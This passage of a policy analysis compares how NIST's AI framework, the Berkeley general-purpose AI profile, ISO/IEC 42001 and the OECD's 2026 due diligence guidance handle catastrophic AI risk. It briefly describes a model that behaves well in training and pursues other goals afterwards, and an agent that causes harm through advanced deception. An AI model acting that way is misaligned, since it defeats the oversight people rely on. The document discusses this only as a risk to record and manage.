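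As of early December 2026, NIST has not published a new version of the framework. It says only that it is revising version 1.0, which remains in use. NIST's *Super intelligence* page, first published in 2017 and updated on 30 September 2026, still lists the framework under its old name. The next version's number will roughly indicate how much has changed, because NIST changes the first digit only for major revisions and would call a minor one 1.1.

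On 7 April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile, which will guide operators towards practices to consider when they use AI. This could reduce the danger that a faulty AI system shuts down a water or power network. But operators can control only how they use a model, and have little influence over how its developer trains it. NIST's framework also bases profiles on the user's own risk tolerance, so unless the agency changes its method, the new profile will not set a common limit either.

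Another NIST project deals with the aftermath of AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The workshop covered attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST plans to explore new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents, and to clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. Sharing reports of small incidents could warn other companies of a larger one, but not of a first catastrophe that had no such precursors.

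### The five tests applied

The framework comes close to passing the first test, but NIST uses the term "catastrophic risks" without defining it or telling companies to search for such risks, and the 2024 profile has a category for only one group of catastrophic dangers. On the second test, a company can cite either the safety passage, which keeps any risk of death from being ranked low, or Manage 1.2, which allows likelihood to reduce the priority of a response.

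The framework fails the third test because it sets no outside limit of its own. NIST does tell organisations to obey any limit the law sets.

The framework's wording passes the fourth test. NIST states a condition under which work "should cease", which is stronger than advice to consider stopping. The pass is weak because the company decides whether the condition holds and has no obligation to use the framework. Outside authors have proposed additions that would make the condition more definite.

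On the fifth test, the framework offers less than the UN principles, which call for formal reports on severe risks. Under Govern 4.2, teams document the potential impacts of their technology and communicate about them "more broadly", but the provision doesn't specify an audience. Under Manage 4.3, they tell affected communities about incidents and errors, which would be too late for a catastrophe. Measure 1.3 calls for assessment by outsiders or by internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, so a company can satisfy it without outside review. Where life and liberty are at stake, NIST says developers should consider adjusting their transparency practices in proportion, but it also asks them to consider the need to protect proprietary information. A developer could therefore identify a catastrophic risk, judge it tolerable and continue its work without telling the public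 or any government.

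## A proposal to add catastrophic risk and human rights to the NIST framework

Under NIST's stop rule, a developer should cease work when catastrophic risks are present, but the rule includes no method for finding them. Four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to supply one while NIST was still drafting its framework. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) offers supplementary guidance on unintended uses and misuses of AI, factors that could lead to catastrophe, harm to human rights, and reporting. The researchers revised it in February 2023, a month after NIST released version 1.0, and observed that NIST treated catastrophic risk as a challenge but gave no detailed guidance on it. Their work combined catastrophic risk and UN human rights standards in one corporate process more than three years before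 the OECD's guidance on AI.

The guidance later grew into a profile of NIST's framework for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different kinds of task. A larger Berkeley team published the first version in November 2023. The latest, version 1.1, is *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025). It is mainly for developers of the largest models, and it also applies to models that developers use only internally.

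### Rating the size of a catastrophe

NIST asks organisations to document the magnitude of each possible impact, but its framework provides no scale. In 2022, Barrett and colleagues adapted one from NIST Special Publication 800-30, an older guide to assessing information-security risks. The scale has five levels, from very low to very high. In the original, an event rates high if it could have a severe or catastrophic effect on the organisation, individuals, other organisations or the nation, and very high if it could have several such effects.

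They expanded this scale to include factors that could lead to catastrophe for society, starting with correlated failure. If hospitals, banks and power companies all build on the same model, one flaw could make them fail together. An assessor who looked at each customer separately would see only smaller accidents. The factors also include systemic impact, such as damage to democratic processes, and the many possible misuses of a general-purpose system.

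An assessor can look for these factors before anything goes wrong, for instance by counting the critical services that depend on a model. But the factors have no weights and do not yield a probability. In the 2025 profile, Barrett and colleagues say only that the impact would typically be greater where more factors are present, and that a later version may include a scoring system.

The scale's top categories are also broad enough to include both severe harm to the organisation and severe harm to society. Under NIST's original definitions, both a major financial loss and loss of life can count as severe or catastrophic. A lawsuit that ruined a developer could therefore get the same rating as the destruction of a city. If the lawsuit were more likely, it would rank higher in any risk register that combines magnitude with likelihood.

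### Scenarios without numbers

Barrett and colleagues tell companies not to ignore a scenario because it is extreme or because they cannot measure it. Their advice covers "Black Swan" events, which are rare surprises with very large consequences. A company can enter such a scenario in its risk register and describe it in words.

One risk the profile covers is that a model trained to follow human intentions might behave well in training and pursue something else afterwards. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that techniques for examining the inside of a model were not yet good enough to assess this risk, but they still tell developers to record it in a risk register or a similar tool. This is firmer than NIST's Measure 3.2, under which an organisation need only consider ways of tracking such risks.

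A risk recorded without a numerical estimate can easily stay in a register for years without being reassessed. The Berkeley profile therefore recommends that companies decide beforehand which events should make them reassess a risk, such as a near miss in a critical system, a safeguard that does not work as expected, or the arrival of much more powerful AI sooner than the company expected. The profile also calls for companies to consider impacts beyond the next year, since a system may do more harm the longer it stays in use.

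The near miss is probably the most useful of these triggers, because it provides some of the evidence that would otherwise be missing before a first catastrophe. But a trigger only starts a new assessment or another planned response, and the company does not have to pause its work in the meantime.

### Human rights as steps in the framework

The human rights part of the 2022 guidance draws heavily on the UN Guiding Principles and the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Barrett and colleagues turn this material into actions under three of NIST's functions: Map, Manage and Govern. It fits fairly naturally because the UN already tells companies to adopt a policy, identify the harms they may be involved in and act on them.

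Under Map 1.1, the profile includes questions based on particular articles of the Declaration. A developer considers whether someone could use the system for surveillance (Article 12) and whether the system could displace workers and lower their standard of living (Articles 23 and 25). For Article 3, which protects life and personal security, the developer asks how the system's "algorithmic decisions" could affect those rights.

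This question is better suited to a program that decides who receives medical treatment than to a model that helps a customer make a pathogen, because the customer, not the model, decides what to do. A developer would be more likely to find the pathogen risk through a separate instruction, also under Map 1.1, to identify foreseeable misuses. Its examples include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

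The profile includes human rights and catastrophic risk in the same process but mostly addresses them separately. Barrett and colleagues do argue that the two are connected, because many harms to individuals can add up to a catastrophe and catastrophes often harm disadvantaged people most.

The profile's guidance on ranking harms is weaker than the UN's interpretive guide, under which companies cannot give a severe harm less priority solely because it is unlikely. Companies should consider the magnitude of impacts, "not just their likelihood", under Map 5.1, especially when the effects would be irreversible and catastrophic. They take both impact and likelihood into account "as appropriate" under Manage 1.2. A company could follow both instructions and still rank a pandemic below a common but much smaller harm.

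### Can a risk register hold a catastrophe?

One design criterion in 2022 was that the guidance should be compatible with enterprise risk management. A company is more likely to adopt guidance that fits the registers and reviews it already has. Barrett and colleagues also argue that risks to society matter to companies partly because they can affect a company's reputation and legal liability. That reason is weakest for a catastrophe, because a company's own losses are limited.

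A risk register works well enough for listing catastrophic risks. A company can assign an owner and a review date to a danger it hasn't measured, and directors who read the register will at least know that the danger exists. This is an improvement for a company that would otherwise have left the danger out.

Because the scale has a low ceiling, the register can give the same rank to impacts of very different severity. The profile partly addresses this by suggesting that, after rating an impact, a company consider estimating the possible deaths or the loss in quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health). Barrett and colleagues say these estimates can reveal which scenarios are orders of magnitude worse than others.

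The estimate of deaths is optional, and the Berkeley team concedes that it has limitations. Even a good estimate of deaths would have to be combined with a poor estimate of probability. It is more reliable for a company to decide beforehand which risks it will not take and leave those out of the ranking. The 2022 guidance proposed such thresholds for a future profile on general-purpose AI, which the Berkeley team then wrote itself.

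### Thresholds for unacceptable risk

Under Map 1.5 of the profile, a developer sets policies on the risks it will not accept. Barrett and colleagues say the developer should consider its own risk tolerance and "broadly recognized notions of unacceptable risks" to users, communities, society and the planet. This narrows the discretion that NIST leaves to companies where no law or other guidance applies. The thresholds for unacceptable risk may be numbers, descriptions or both.

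The proposal's example concerns an AI agent, a system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal. A company should not develop or deploy an agent capable of causing physical or psychological harm, for instance through advanced deception, if the agent has a substantial chance of not following human intentions correctly and the company cannot adequately prevent or detect this.

For models that may have unknown properties, the profile suggests a margin of safety between the worst plausible failure and the threshold. Engineers do something similar when they design a bridge to carry more than its expected load. A margin helps when tests may miss a dangerous ability, although someone still has to judge which failures are plausible.

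The profile also connects the thresholds to decisions. It repeats NIST's stop rule, which the Core leaves out, under Map 1.5 and under Manage 1.1, where a company decides whether to go ahead with a major stage of development or a major investment. If the company goes ahead, the profile recommends controls such as enlarging the model in increments and testing it after each one. A developer that plans to let anyone download its model should first release it in stages, because the developer cannot shut down downloaded copies.

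The profile's weak point is its treatment of probability. It tells companies to prevent risks that they have not adequately mitigated and that have a "substantial probability" of a catastrophic outcome. This wording avoids the problem that NIST's rule is too strict if read literally, but it also fails to cover the kind of disaster that most needs separate treatment. A developer could say that a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic is not substantial, even though the expected number of deaths would be enormous.

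Barrett and colleagues quote NIST's rule, which has no minimum probability, and say that NIST "strongly suggests" treating catastrophic risks as unacceptable. A better rule would set a lower probability threshold for risks that could kill more people. The profile does not rule out such a threshold, but a company would have to write its own.

Barrett and colleagues intended to update the profile about once a year, and named AI agents among the subjects that needed more work. Version 1.1 is now almost two years old. The same Berkeley centre published a separate profile for agents in February 2026. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reported that the 67-page document addresses risks that model-centred approaches do not adequately cover.

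### Trying the profile on real models

In *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2023) tested the first version of the guidance on GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. They rated how far each developer had fulfilled each of the main steps as high, medium or low, or as unclear where they could not find enough information.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledged two limits of the test. They used only public information, and they applied the guidance after the developers had finished the models. The test could show that an outsider can apply the guidance and that some steps leave public evidence. But an unclear rating could mean either that a developer skipped a step or that it took the step without disclosing it. The test also could not show whether following the guidance would have changed a decision to train or release a model, which matters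 most for a stop rule. The team published a second set of tests, on newer models, alongside version 1.1.

### What NIST adopted

In their comments on the second draft of the framework, UC Berkeley researchers listed three earlier submissions they had made to NIST between September 2021 and April 2022. The final framework includes catastrophic risks in its stop rule, but it would be hard to show that the Berkeley comments are the reason. NIST did not adopt the adapted scale or the list of societal factors.

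The team tried again when NIST was preparing its generative AI profile. UC Berkeley's *NIST 2023 RFI on AI EO* (2024) offered the November 2023 profile as a resource. NIST's working group had a narrower scope. According to the reprint in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*, the group concentrated on governance, pre-deployment testing, incident disclosure, and content provenance (tracing where content came from).

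NIST also reworded the framework's stop rule in the generative AI profile, replacing "catastrophic risks are present" with "large-scale risks could occur". Barrett and colleagues describe the two passages as similar. "Large-scale" is milder than "catastrophic", but "could occur" is, if anything, a broader condition than "are present".

The Berkeley profile's borrowing from NIST is easier to trace, because version 1.1 added many actions from NIST's generative AI profile. It also reproduces long extracts from the Playbook, NIST's voluntary suggestions for applying the framework. NIST plans to update the Playbook after it revises the framework, so the Berkeley team will have to update its profile to match. Revising the framework also gives NIST another chance to adopt the scale or the thresholds.

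### How the guidance does on the five tests

The Berkeley guidance passes the first test because it names catastrophic risk as a category, and the profile sets a minimum expectation that developers find out whether their models could lead to catastrophic impacts.

On the second test, the guidance's instruction not to ignore extreme or unmeasurable scenarios should keep a rare disaster in the risk register, but the disaster's low likelihood can still lower its rank.

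The profile comes closer than the NIST framework to passing the third test, because a developer has to look beyond its own risk tolerance. It still fails, because the developer decides which notions of unacceptable risk are broadly recognised. Barrett and colleagues thought this kind of voluntary guidance was insufficient, and wanted governments to make such standards mandatory and let regulators enforce them. They cited the turmoil in OpenAI's leadership in late 2023 as a sign that commitments are fragile when they depend on executives.

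The profile passes the fourth test on its wording, as the NIST framework does, because it repeats the stop rule. A developer that follows the profile will encounter the rule when making the decision, but can use the words "substantial probability" to argue that the rule does not apply.

The guidance does best on the fifth test. Developers should report identified risk factors to regulators, affected communities and others "as appropriate", and the recommended controls include independent audits. The profile also sensibly allows developers to leave dangerous details out of public documents, especially if auditors or other suitable outsiders can see them. If a model could help someone make a pathogen, an outsider could then check its safeguards without attackers learning how to defeat them.

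## ISO/IEC 42001 and the certification of AI management

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements, and an outside auditor can certify that a company meets them, whereas NIST's framework and the Berkeley profile are guidance that a company can follow in whole or in part. ISO published the standard in December 2023 with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology. In March 2026 the European standards body CEN approved it without changes, under the catalogue title ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023). CEN gave its members until September to adopt it nationally, but companies' use of it remains voluntary.

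ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, which means it governs how an organisation runs a process, not what the process must achieve. The best-known standards of this kind are ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. All three share a clause structure, so a company can run them as one system. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted ISO/IEC 42001 word for word as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). Both versions apply to organisations of any size that provide or use AI.

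### What a company has to do

| Clause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 6.1.1 Risk criteria | Set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones |
| 6.1.2 Risk assessment | Identify risks, analyse their consequences and likelihood, compare them with the criteria and rank them |
| 6.1.3 Risk treatment | Choose responses and controls, justify the choice, and obtain management's approval of the plan and of the risk that remains |
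| 6.1.4 Impact assessment | Determine what the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to individuals, groups and societies |
| 8.2 to 8.4 Operation | Repeat both assessments at planned intervals and around significant changes; carry out the treatment plan and check that it works |

A control is any measure that keeps a risk at its present level or changes it. Annex A lists 38 controls, and a company does not have to use them all. It compares the controls it has chosen with the list and records the result in a statement of applicability, with a reason for including or leaving out each one. It may leave out a control, for example, because it judged the control unnecessary in its risk assessment.

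Four of the controls, in section A.5, concern impact assessment. They call for an assessment process, records kept for a defined period, and separate assessments of the effects on individuals and on society. A company that left out the control on society would still have to assess those effects, because clause 6.1.4 contains the same duty and companies cannot opt out of the clauses.

### One severe risk, from discovery to acceptance

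If a developer is about to release a model that might help a novice make a pathogen, the risk should first appear in the impact assessment. Clause 6.1.4 covers foreseeable misuse, and under the guidance on societal impacts in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, organisations are to analyse "how actors can misuse AI systems". Most of the guidance's examples are smaller in scale, such as deepfakes, biased criminal justice, refused loans and self-driving cars that injure people. But its list of areas includes national security and physical harm, so the developer can record the risk of a pandemic there. At this stage, the assessment covers the effects on society but not yet the effects on the company.

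The clause covers dangers that arise before release less clearly. It opens with the consequences of developing, providing or using AI, but its sentence on what the assessment must determine starts from deployment. A developer could read that sentence as excluding the theft of an unreleased model.

The developer must then "consider" the results in its risk assessment. Clause 6.1.2 requires that assessment to identify risks that "aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives", and the developer writes those objectives itself, so whether harm to society counts as a risk may depend on what it has written. An annex suggests safety as an objective, along with fairness, privacy, maintainability and others, but it is informative and the developer need not follow it. A pandemic plainly counts as a risk if the developer has made safety an objective. If its objectives are accuracy and privacy, the assessment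 may include a pandemic only because a conscientious assessor adds it.

Once the risk is in the assessment, the company considers the consequences for itself, for individuals and for societies, and sets a level of risk. The standard has no rule for combining the three. The company may base the level on the worst consequence, or it may average them, in which case a disaster for everyone else would score lower if the company's own loss was modest.

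ISO/IEC 42001 also lacks the UN principles' rule against offsetting harms with benefits. ISO and IEC define risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which may be good or bad, and the company plans for risks and opportunities together.

The company assesses "where applicable, the realistic likelihood" of each risk. "Where applicable" lets an assessor leave out a probability that nobody can estimate, which is better than inventing one. But "realistic" gives a sceptical colleague grounds to treat an unprecedented event as negligible.

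Next the company compares the risk with the criteria it set under clause 6.1.1. Its AI policy should reflect, among other things, its business strategy, the amount of risk it is willing to take, the law, and the effects on interested parties. An interested party is anyone the company's decisions can affect, so the possible victims of a pandemic qualify. But the company determines which parties are relevant and which of their requirements it will address. NIST pairs its subcategory on risk tolerance with these clauses in a table that matches its framework to a late draft of the standard. The pairing is apt because under both documents the company decides how much risk to accept.

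If the pathogen risk exceeds the criteria, the developer has to treat it, perhaps with a filter that refuses dangerous requests. No control in Annex A deals specifically with weapons, so the developer would design one or borrow one from elsewhere, as clause 6.1.3 allows. "Designated management" then approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk. These managers need not be directors or independent of the people who want to release the model, and the standard sets no limit on the remaining risk they may accept.

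The duties are firmer once a system is in operation. If users learn to get round the filter, the treatment no longer works, and clause 8.3 requires the company to review it and update the plan. The company can keep selling the model in the meantime. A company repeats its risk assessment when significant changes "are proposed or occur", but clause 8.4, on impact assessment, mentions only proposed changes. If a deployed model turned out to be more dangerous than expected, the company would clearly have to repeat the risk assessment, but perhaps not the impact assessment until its next scheduled date.

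### The companion standards

The word "catastrophic" does not appear in ISO/IEC 42001, so a company might expect to find catastrophic risk covered in one of the four related standards.

ISO/IEC 23894 applies ISO 31000, the source of NIST's definition of risk, to AI. In its European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024), the purpose of risk management is "the creation and protection of value", and the governing body defines how much risk the organisation wants to take. This closely follows the corporate tradition. Some of the advice would still help with a rare disaster. The standard tells companies to look out for previously unknown risks and warns that a system may affect more people than the company first foresaw. It also warns that historical information about AI can be limited, but tells organisations only that they "should take this into account".

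ISO/IEC 42005 gives detailed guidance on impact assessment. The law firm CMS notes in *ISO/IEC 42005:2025* that ISO released the standard in May 2025 and that it does not require certification. A company following it assesses the magnitude and likelihood of each impact, and sets thresholds for "sensitive" and "restricted" uses that lead to escalation or further review. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), defines a sensitive use as one that can have "a significant adverse impact" on individuals, groups or societies. This is the closest any of these standards comes to a category for the worst outcomes, but it is much broader than that, since a program that wrongly turns down mortgage applicants would also meet the definition.

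The same draft defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the developer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable behaviour of intended users". The notes mention children, the elderly and people with disabilities, which fits the definition's origin in product safety. A terrorist who signs up for a general-purpose chatbot is arguably an intended user, since the developer built it for the public, but a spy who steals the model is not. An assessor who relied on this definition alone could therefore leave out theft, although the broader guidance in ISO/IEC 42001 on how "actors" misuse systems suggests including it.

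ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. Because it governs auditors rather than AI developers, it would be an odd place for a limit on catastrophic risk, but it could affect how well auditors understand what developers show them.

The OECD matches clauses from several of these standards to its own due diligence steps, but cautions that the result is "not an equivalency framework".

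### A frontier developer's certificate

Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, and called itself one of the first frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) to do so. Schellman Compliance issued the certificate and was accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, a US organisation that checks certifiers. Anthropic describes the certificate as independent validation that it has "a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate potential risks". That description is fair, because such a certificate can attest that a company has a system for dealing with risks, but not that any particular model is safe. Anthropic has since released several generations of models, which Schellman could not have examined when it issued the certificate.

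Under clause 4.3, a company sets the boundaries of its own management system, and the standard's definitions allow that system to cover only part of the organisation. The "top management" responsible for it is then whoever runs that part. A developer could therefore certify the division that sells access to its models and leave out the one that trains them.

Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 42001 among its credentials on a help page about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API, and sends users of its consumer plans to a different page. The help page does not settle whether the certificate covers the consumer products, let alone the training of new models or their use inside the company. To find out, readers can consult the certificate, which Anthropic offers through its online Trust Center.

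A certificate's scope affects which catastrophic risks it covers. The risk of misuse involving pathogens arises mostly once customers have access, so a certificate limited to commercial products could cover it but miss theft or loss of control, which can happen before release. A buyer who wants to know whether the certified management system addresses those dangers should ask for the exact scope and the statement of applicability.

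### Process and safety

Critics of management system standards have long said that a firm making life jackets that sink could get an ISO 9001 certificate, as long as it made every one to the same specification. The same criticism applies to ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor checks that the developer has risk criteria, applied them, recorded the results and got the right signature, but largely does not assess whether the criteria were any good. A developer that tolerates a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic can hold the same certificate as one that tolerates one in a million, so a customer cannot tell from the certificate how much risk a developer accepts.

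An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may be worse than none if people take it as proof of safety. ISO and IEC say that certification against ISO 9001 "inspires customer confidence", and suggest that adopting the AI standard alongside it can strengthen that confidence. Buyers of ordinary products eventually find out if their confidence was misplaced, because the product breaks or many customers complain. But when a risk has never materialised, careless and careful developers have the same clean record until a disaster happens.

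Defenders can reply that nobody can control a process that leaves no records. A regulator who wanted to limit the risk of AI-assisted pandemics would need to know which tests the developer ran, what they found and who approved the release. A certified company already has to keep much of this on file. Under the guidance in Annex B, it should also let employees report concerns anonymously and protect them from reprisals, which might reveal a hidden danger sooner than an audit would.

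An audit can also hold a company to its own commitments. Control A.6.2.5 requires a company to make sure that a system meets the appropriate requirements before deployment, and the guidance suggests test results and management sign-offs. If a developer has written that it will not release a model that gives a novice substantial help with a pathogen, and then releases one, the auditor can record a nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement), provided the control is in the developer's statement of applicability. The company must then correct the failure, deal with its consequences and consider how to remove the cause. Anthropic says the certificate builds on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments about dangerous capabilities. If Anthropic used that policy's thresholds as its risk criteria, an auditor could check whether it applied them, but not whether they were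 strict enough.

The reply is right that control requires records and named decision-makers, and companies that lack them are unlikely to manage a catastrophic risk well except by luck. But because these are not sufficient for control, the argument supports ISO/IEC 42001 only as a foundation for limits that someone else sets, and it doesn't justify treating the certificate as a substitute for those limits. Developers could narrow the gap themselves by publishing their risk criteria with the certificate, which the standard allows but does not require.

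### ISO/IEC 42001 and the five tests

On the first test, ISO/IEC 42001 has a category for harm to society but none for catastrophe. The category covers death and injury, but also taxes, access to loans and greenhouse gas emissions, so a company can complete a respectable assessment of societal impacts without considering any event that would kill large numbers of people.

The standard also fails the second test. A company ranks risks by its own criteria, and no provision stops it from ranking a disaster last because it is unlikely. The standard fails the third test because the company also uses those criteria to decide which risks are acceptable, within the limits of the law.

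A release criterion is the closest thing to a stop rule in ISO/IEC 42001. It falls short of the fourth test because the organisation chooses the criterion and can rewrite it, and because it applies to deployment but not to training. The guidance on testing is even looser. When a system does not meet the documented criteria, the organisation should "reconsider or manage the deficiencies", so it may manage them and continue. The standard has no equivalent of NIST's instruction to cease work.

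On the fifth test, certification adds what the earlier frameworks lack, an outsider who examines the company's records without waiting for a complaint. The standard requires only internal audits, so this outside check happens only if the company chooses to seek a certificate. Other outsiders have less access. The company can share the results of an impact assessment "where appropriate" with interested parties that it defines, and it reports to authorities where a law or contract requires it. The auditor's task is also narrow. If managers had knowingly accepted a one-in-a-hundred chance of a pandemic, the auditor would have no nonconformity to record as long as the company's criteria allowed that risk and the paperwork was in order.

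## How the OECD's 2026 guidance joins the frameworks

A company that follows NIST's framework or holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate already does part of what the OECD means by due diligence. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) matches provisions of those and other frameworks to its six due diligence steps, so a company can see which of its existing work is relevant and where it has more to do. The guidance is voluntary and does not change the other frameworks.

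### From the 2023 revision to publication

When governments revised the MNE Guidelines in 2023, they called on companies to carry out due diligence on harm related to science, technology and innovation. OECD Watch, which represents civil society in the OECD's work on the guidelines, says its members "fought hard" for new expectations about technology.

In the same year the OECD published *Advancing accountability in AI*, a report on the steps that several AI risk frameworks share. In these steps, a company defines the scope and context of a system, assesses its risks, treats them and keeps monitoring the results. The OECD uses the steps in its 2026 glossary to compare the vocabulary of different frameworks. The report also grouped companies by their activities, and the OECD later developed that grouping into its current one. The OECD cites another of its 2023 papers for its claim that due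 diligence is "broadly aligned" with AI risk frameworks.

The instruction to write practical guidance came in May 2024, after OECD governments had adopted their revised AI Principles, which are recommendations on trustworthy AI. A digital policy committee and an investment committee, whose remit includes responsible business conduct, supervised the work. According to the OECD, they relied on an expert group of over 100 representatives of governments, companies, workers and civil society.

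The committees approved the guidance on 26 January 2026, according to the OECD's Korean edition. The OECD released it at the India AI Impact Summit, and *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (Petterson, 2026) dates its publication to 19 February. The launch post, *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance* (Abelson and Bijelic, 2026), lists the guidance's backers as all OECD member countries, 17 partner governments and the EU. Those governments have agreed to promote due diligence, a much smaller commitment than agreeing to enforce it.

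### The tables

Each of the six steps opens with a table of related provisions in other frameworks, which the OECD calls a roadmap. The table for Step 1 covers 18 documents, ranging from voluntary guides by Australia and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations to binding EU laws. A company finds the framework it already uses and reads off the relevant parts. The OECD gives these entries for NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, where numbers beginning with A refer to the standard's list of controls:

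| Due diligence step | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Embed in policies and management systems | Govern | Clauses 4 to 10; A.2.2 to A.2.4; A.5.2 |
| 2. Identify and assess impacts | Govern 1 and 4; Map 1 to 5 | 6.1.1, 6.1.2, 6.1.4, 8.2, 8.4; A.5.2 to A.5.5 |
| 3. Cease, prevent and mitigate | Map 1; Manage 1 to 4 | 6.1.3, 8.3; A.5.2 to A.5.5; A.7.2 to A.7.6 |
| 4. Track results | Measure 1 and 4 | 8.1, 9, 10; A.6.2.6, A.6.2.8, A.8.4 |
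| 5. Communicate | Manage 4 | 7.4; A.6.2.7, A.8.2, A.8.4, A.8.5 |
| 6. Provide or co-operate in remedy | No entry | No entry |

The OECD warns that this is not a table of equivalence. An entry means that a provision deals with a similar subject, but its scope may be different. For example, the OECD lists all of NIST's Manage function under Step 3. Manage 1.3 lets a company accept a high-priority risk or transfer it to an insurer, while under Step 3 it should cease, prevent or mitigate harm. A company could therefore follow Manage 1.3 fully and still not meet Step 3.

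The OECD says that a company that meaningfully implements other frameworks can meet "many of the expectations" of due diligence. It also warns companies not to treat its guidance as a blueprint for complying with the law. The tables are best read as an index. They save a compliance officer some searching but do not show whether the company has done enough.

### What the tables leave out

By Step 6 the list has shrunk from 18 documents to seven, and NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act are no longer on it. This fits the OECD's claim that due diligence closes gaps in other frameworks, particularly on remediation and stakeholder engagement. NIST asks companies to plan how they will respond to incidents and recover from them, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires a certified company to correct its failures and deal with the consequences. The OECD goes further and asks a company that caused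 or contributed to a harm to try to put the injured people back in the position they would have been in without it. The company can do this through restitution, compensation, medical or legal help, an apology, or a guarantee that the harm will not recur.

Most of that list would be useless after a catastrophe, except for guarantees of non-repetition. The OECD includes terminating the system among these guarantees, and shutting down a model that had helped to kill a million people could prevent a second attack. Still, the step where the OECD goes furthest beyond NIST and ISO does the least about a disaster of this size.

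A framework may address a topic even where its row is empty. For example, the Council of Europe's method for assessing AI has an entry called "Access to Remedies" under Step 3 but does not appear under Step 6.

Two of the four categories in NIST's Measure function, Measure 2 and Measure 3, appear under none of the six steps, and this gap is harder to explain than the other. Measure 2 covers testing a system, and Measure 3 covers tracking risks over time. Both are directly relevant to a disaster that has never happened. The entry for Step 2, where companies assess their risks, lists only Govern and Map, even though the OECD's glossary treats "measure" as NIST's word for what the OECD calls "assess".

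This looks like an oversight for Measure 2. In its practical examples for Step 4, the OECD tells companies to document the test sets, metrics and tools they use to evaluate a system, which is almost word for word what NIST asks for in Measure 2.1. No example comes nearly as close to Measure 3.2, which covers risks that are hard to measure. The closest ones are about looking for risks a company missed before. A company that already applies all of NIST's framework is unaffected, but one that starts from the OECD's tables and looks up only the listed provisions could skip the part of NIST's framework that keeps an unmeasured risk on record.

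### The glossary

The glossary compares eight terms or groups of terms. Each entry gives the OECD's usage, other frameworks' usage, and the term's meaning in the guidance. The differences are often slight. For instance, "define", "identify", "map" and "scope" all refer to roughly the same early stage of the work.

NIST's framework and ISO 31000 treat risk as covering both good and bad outcomes. The OECD keeps the definition in the MNE Guidelines, which covers only harm to others. It adds that this includes AI hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to an injury, the disruption of critical infrastructure or certain other harms. A developer that discovers its model can explain how to culture a dangerous virus has arguably found a hazard, even though no one has been hurt and no one can quantify the chance of harm.

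The entry on treating risk is also stricter than NIST's approach, although the OECD calls that approach "generally consistent" with its own. The OECD notes that NIST's options include transferring and accepting a risk, but it defines treatment as ceasing, preventing or mitigating. A developer that only insured itself against the consequences of an AI-assisted attack would therefore have responded to the risk in NIST's sense without treating it in the OECD's. In the same entry, the OECD promises further discussion of the word "remedy", but the glossary has no entry for it.

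The OECD is more accommodating on assessment. It notes that some frameworks assess risks to the company, and allows its own term to cover those too.

### Beyond the developer

The OECD identifies business relationships as the main difference between due diligence and other forms of risk management, which concentrate on an organisation's own operations and products. The 2026 guidance accordingly addresses companies in three groups:

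- Group 1 supplies what AI developers need, including data, labelling, code, finance, cloud computing and chips.
- Group 2 designs, builds, tests, deploys or operates AI systems.
- Group 3 uses AI systems in its own business, as a bank or a manufacturer might.

A company can belong to more than one group. Most of the practical examples are for Group 2. The OECD leaves mining raw materials and manufacturing hardware components to separate guidance.

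Suppose again that a developer is training a model that might help someone make a pathogen. NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are written mainly for the organisation managing its own system. The OECD's guidance also covers the cloud company that rents the developer computing power and the drug company that plans to use the finished model. If their checks flag the developer as high-risk, they should ask it which significant risks it has found, how it ranked them, and what it has done about them. If the developer will not answer in enough detail, the OECD suggests consulting academic studies, NGO reports or firms that rate AI safety, while continuing to press for disclosure.

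This could be a useful check on a developer, since a large customer can refuse to sign a contract until it has seen the test results, which a member of the public cannot do. But it is unclear how often it would work. OECD Watch's *50 years of the OECD Guidelines* (2026) reports that the OECD presented data at a meeting in Paris in July 2026 showing that businesses overwhelmingly fail to carry out due diligence beyond their direct suppliers. If the drug company buys from a software firm that rents a model from the developer, the developer is not one of the drug company's direct suppliers.

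### Causing, contributing and being linked

As under the UN principles, what a company should do about a harm depends on whether it causes the harm, contributes to it or is only directly linked to it through a business partner. The OECD counts a company as contributing when its activities combine with another party's to cause the harm, or when it facilitates the harm or gives another party an incentive to cause it. The contribution must be more than trivial.

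The OECD illustrates contribution to harm with a hypothetical example. Company X sells a system that scans workers' emails and internal messages, monitors them through cameras, and flags those who often speak badly of their employer. Company A, which has reportedly been fined for unlawful union-busting, buys the system for a warehouse and uses its output to dismiss people it believes are organising a union. The OECD concludes that Company X contributed to the harm because the intended use was likely to be harmful, the design lacked sufficient safeguards, and the customer's record made abuse more likely.

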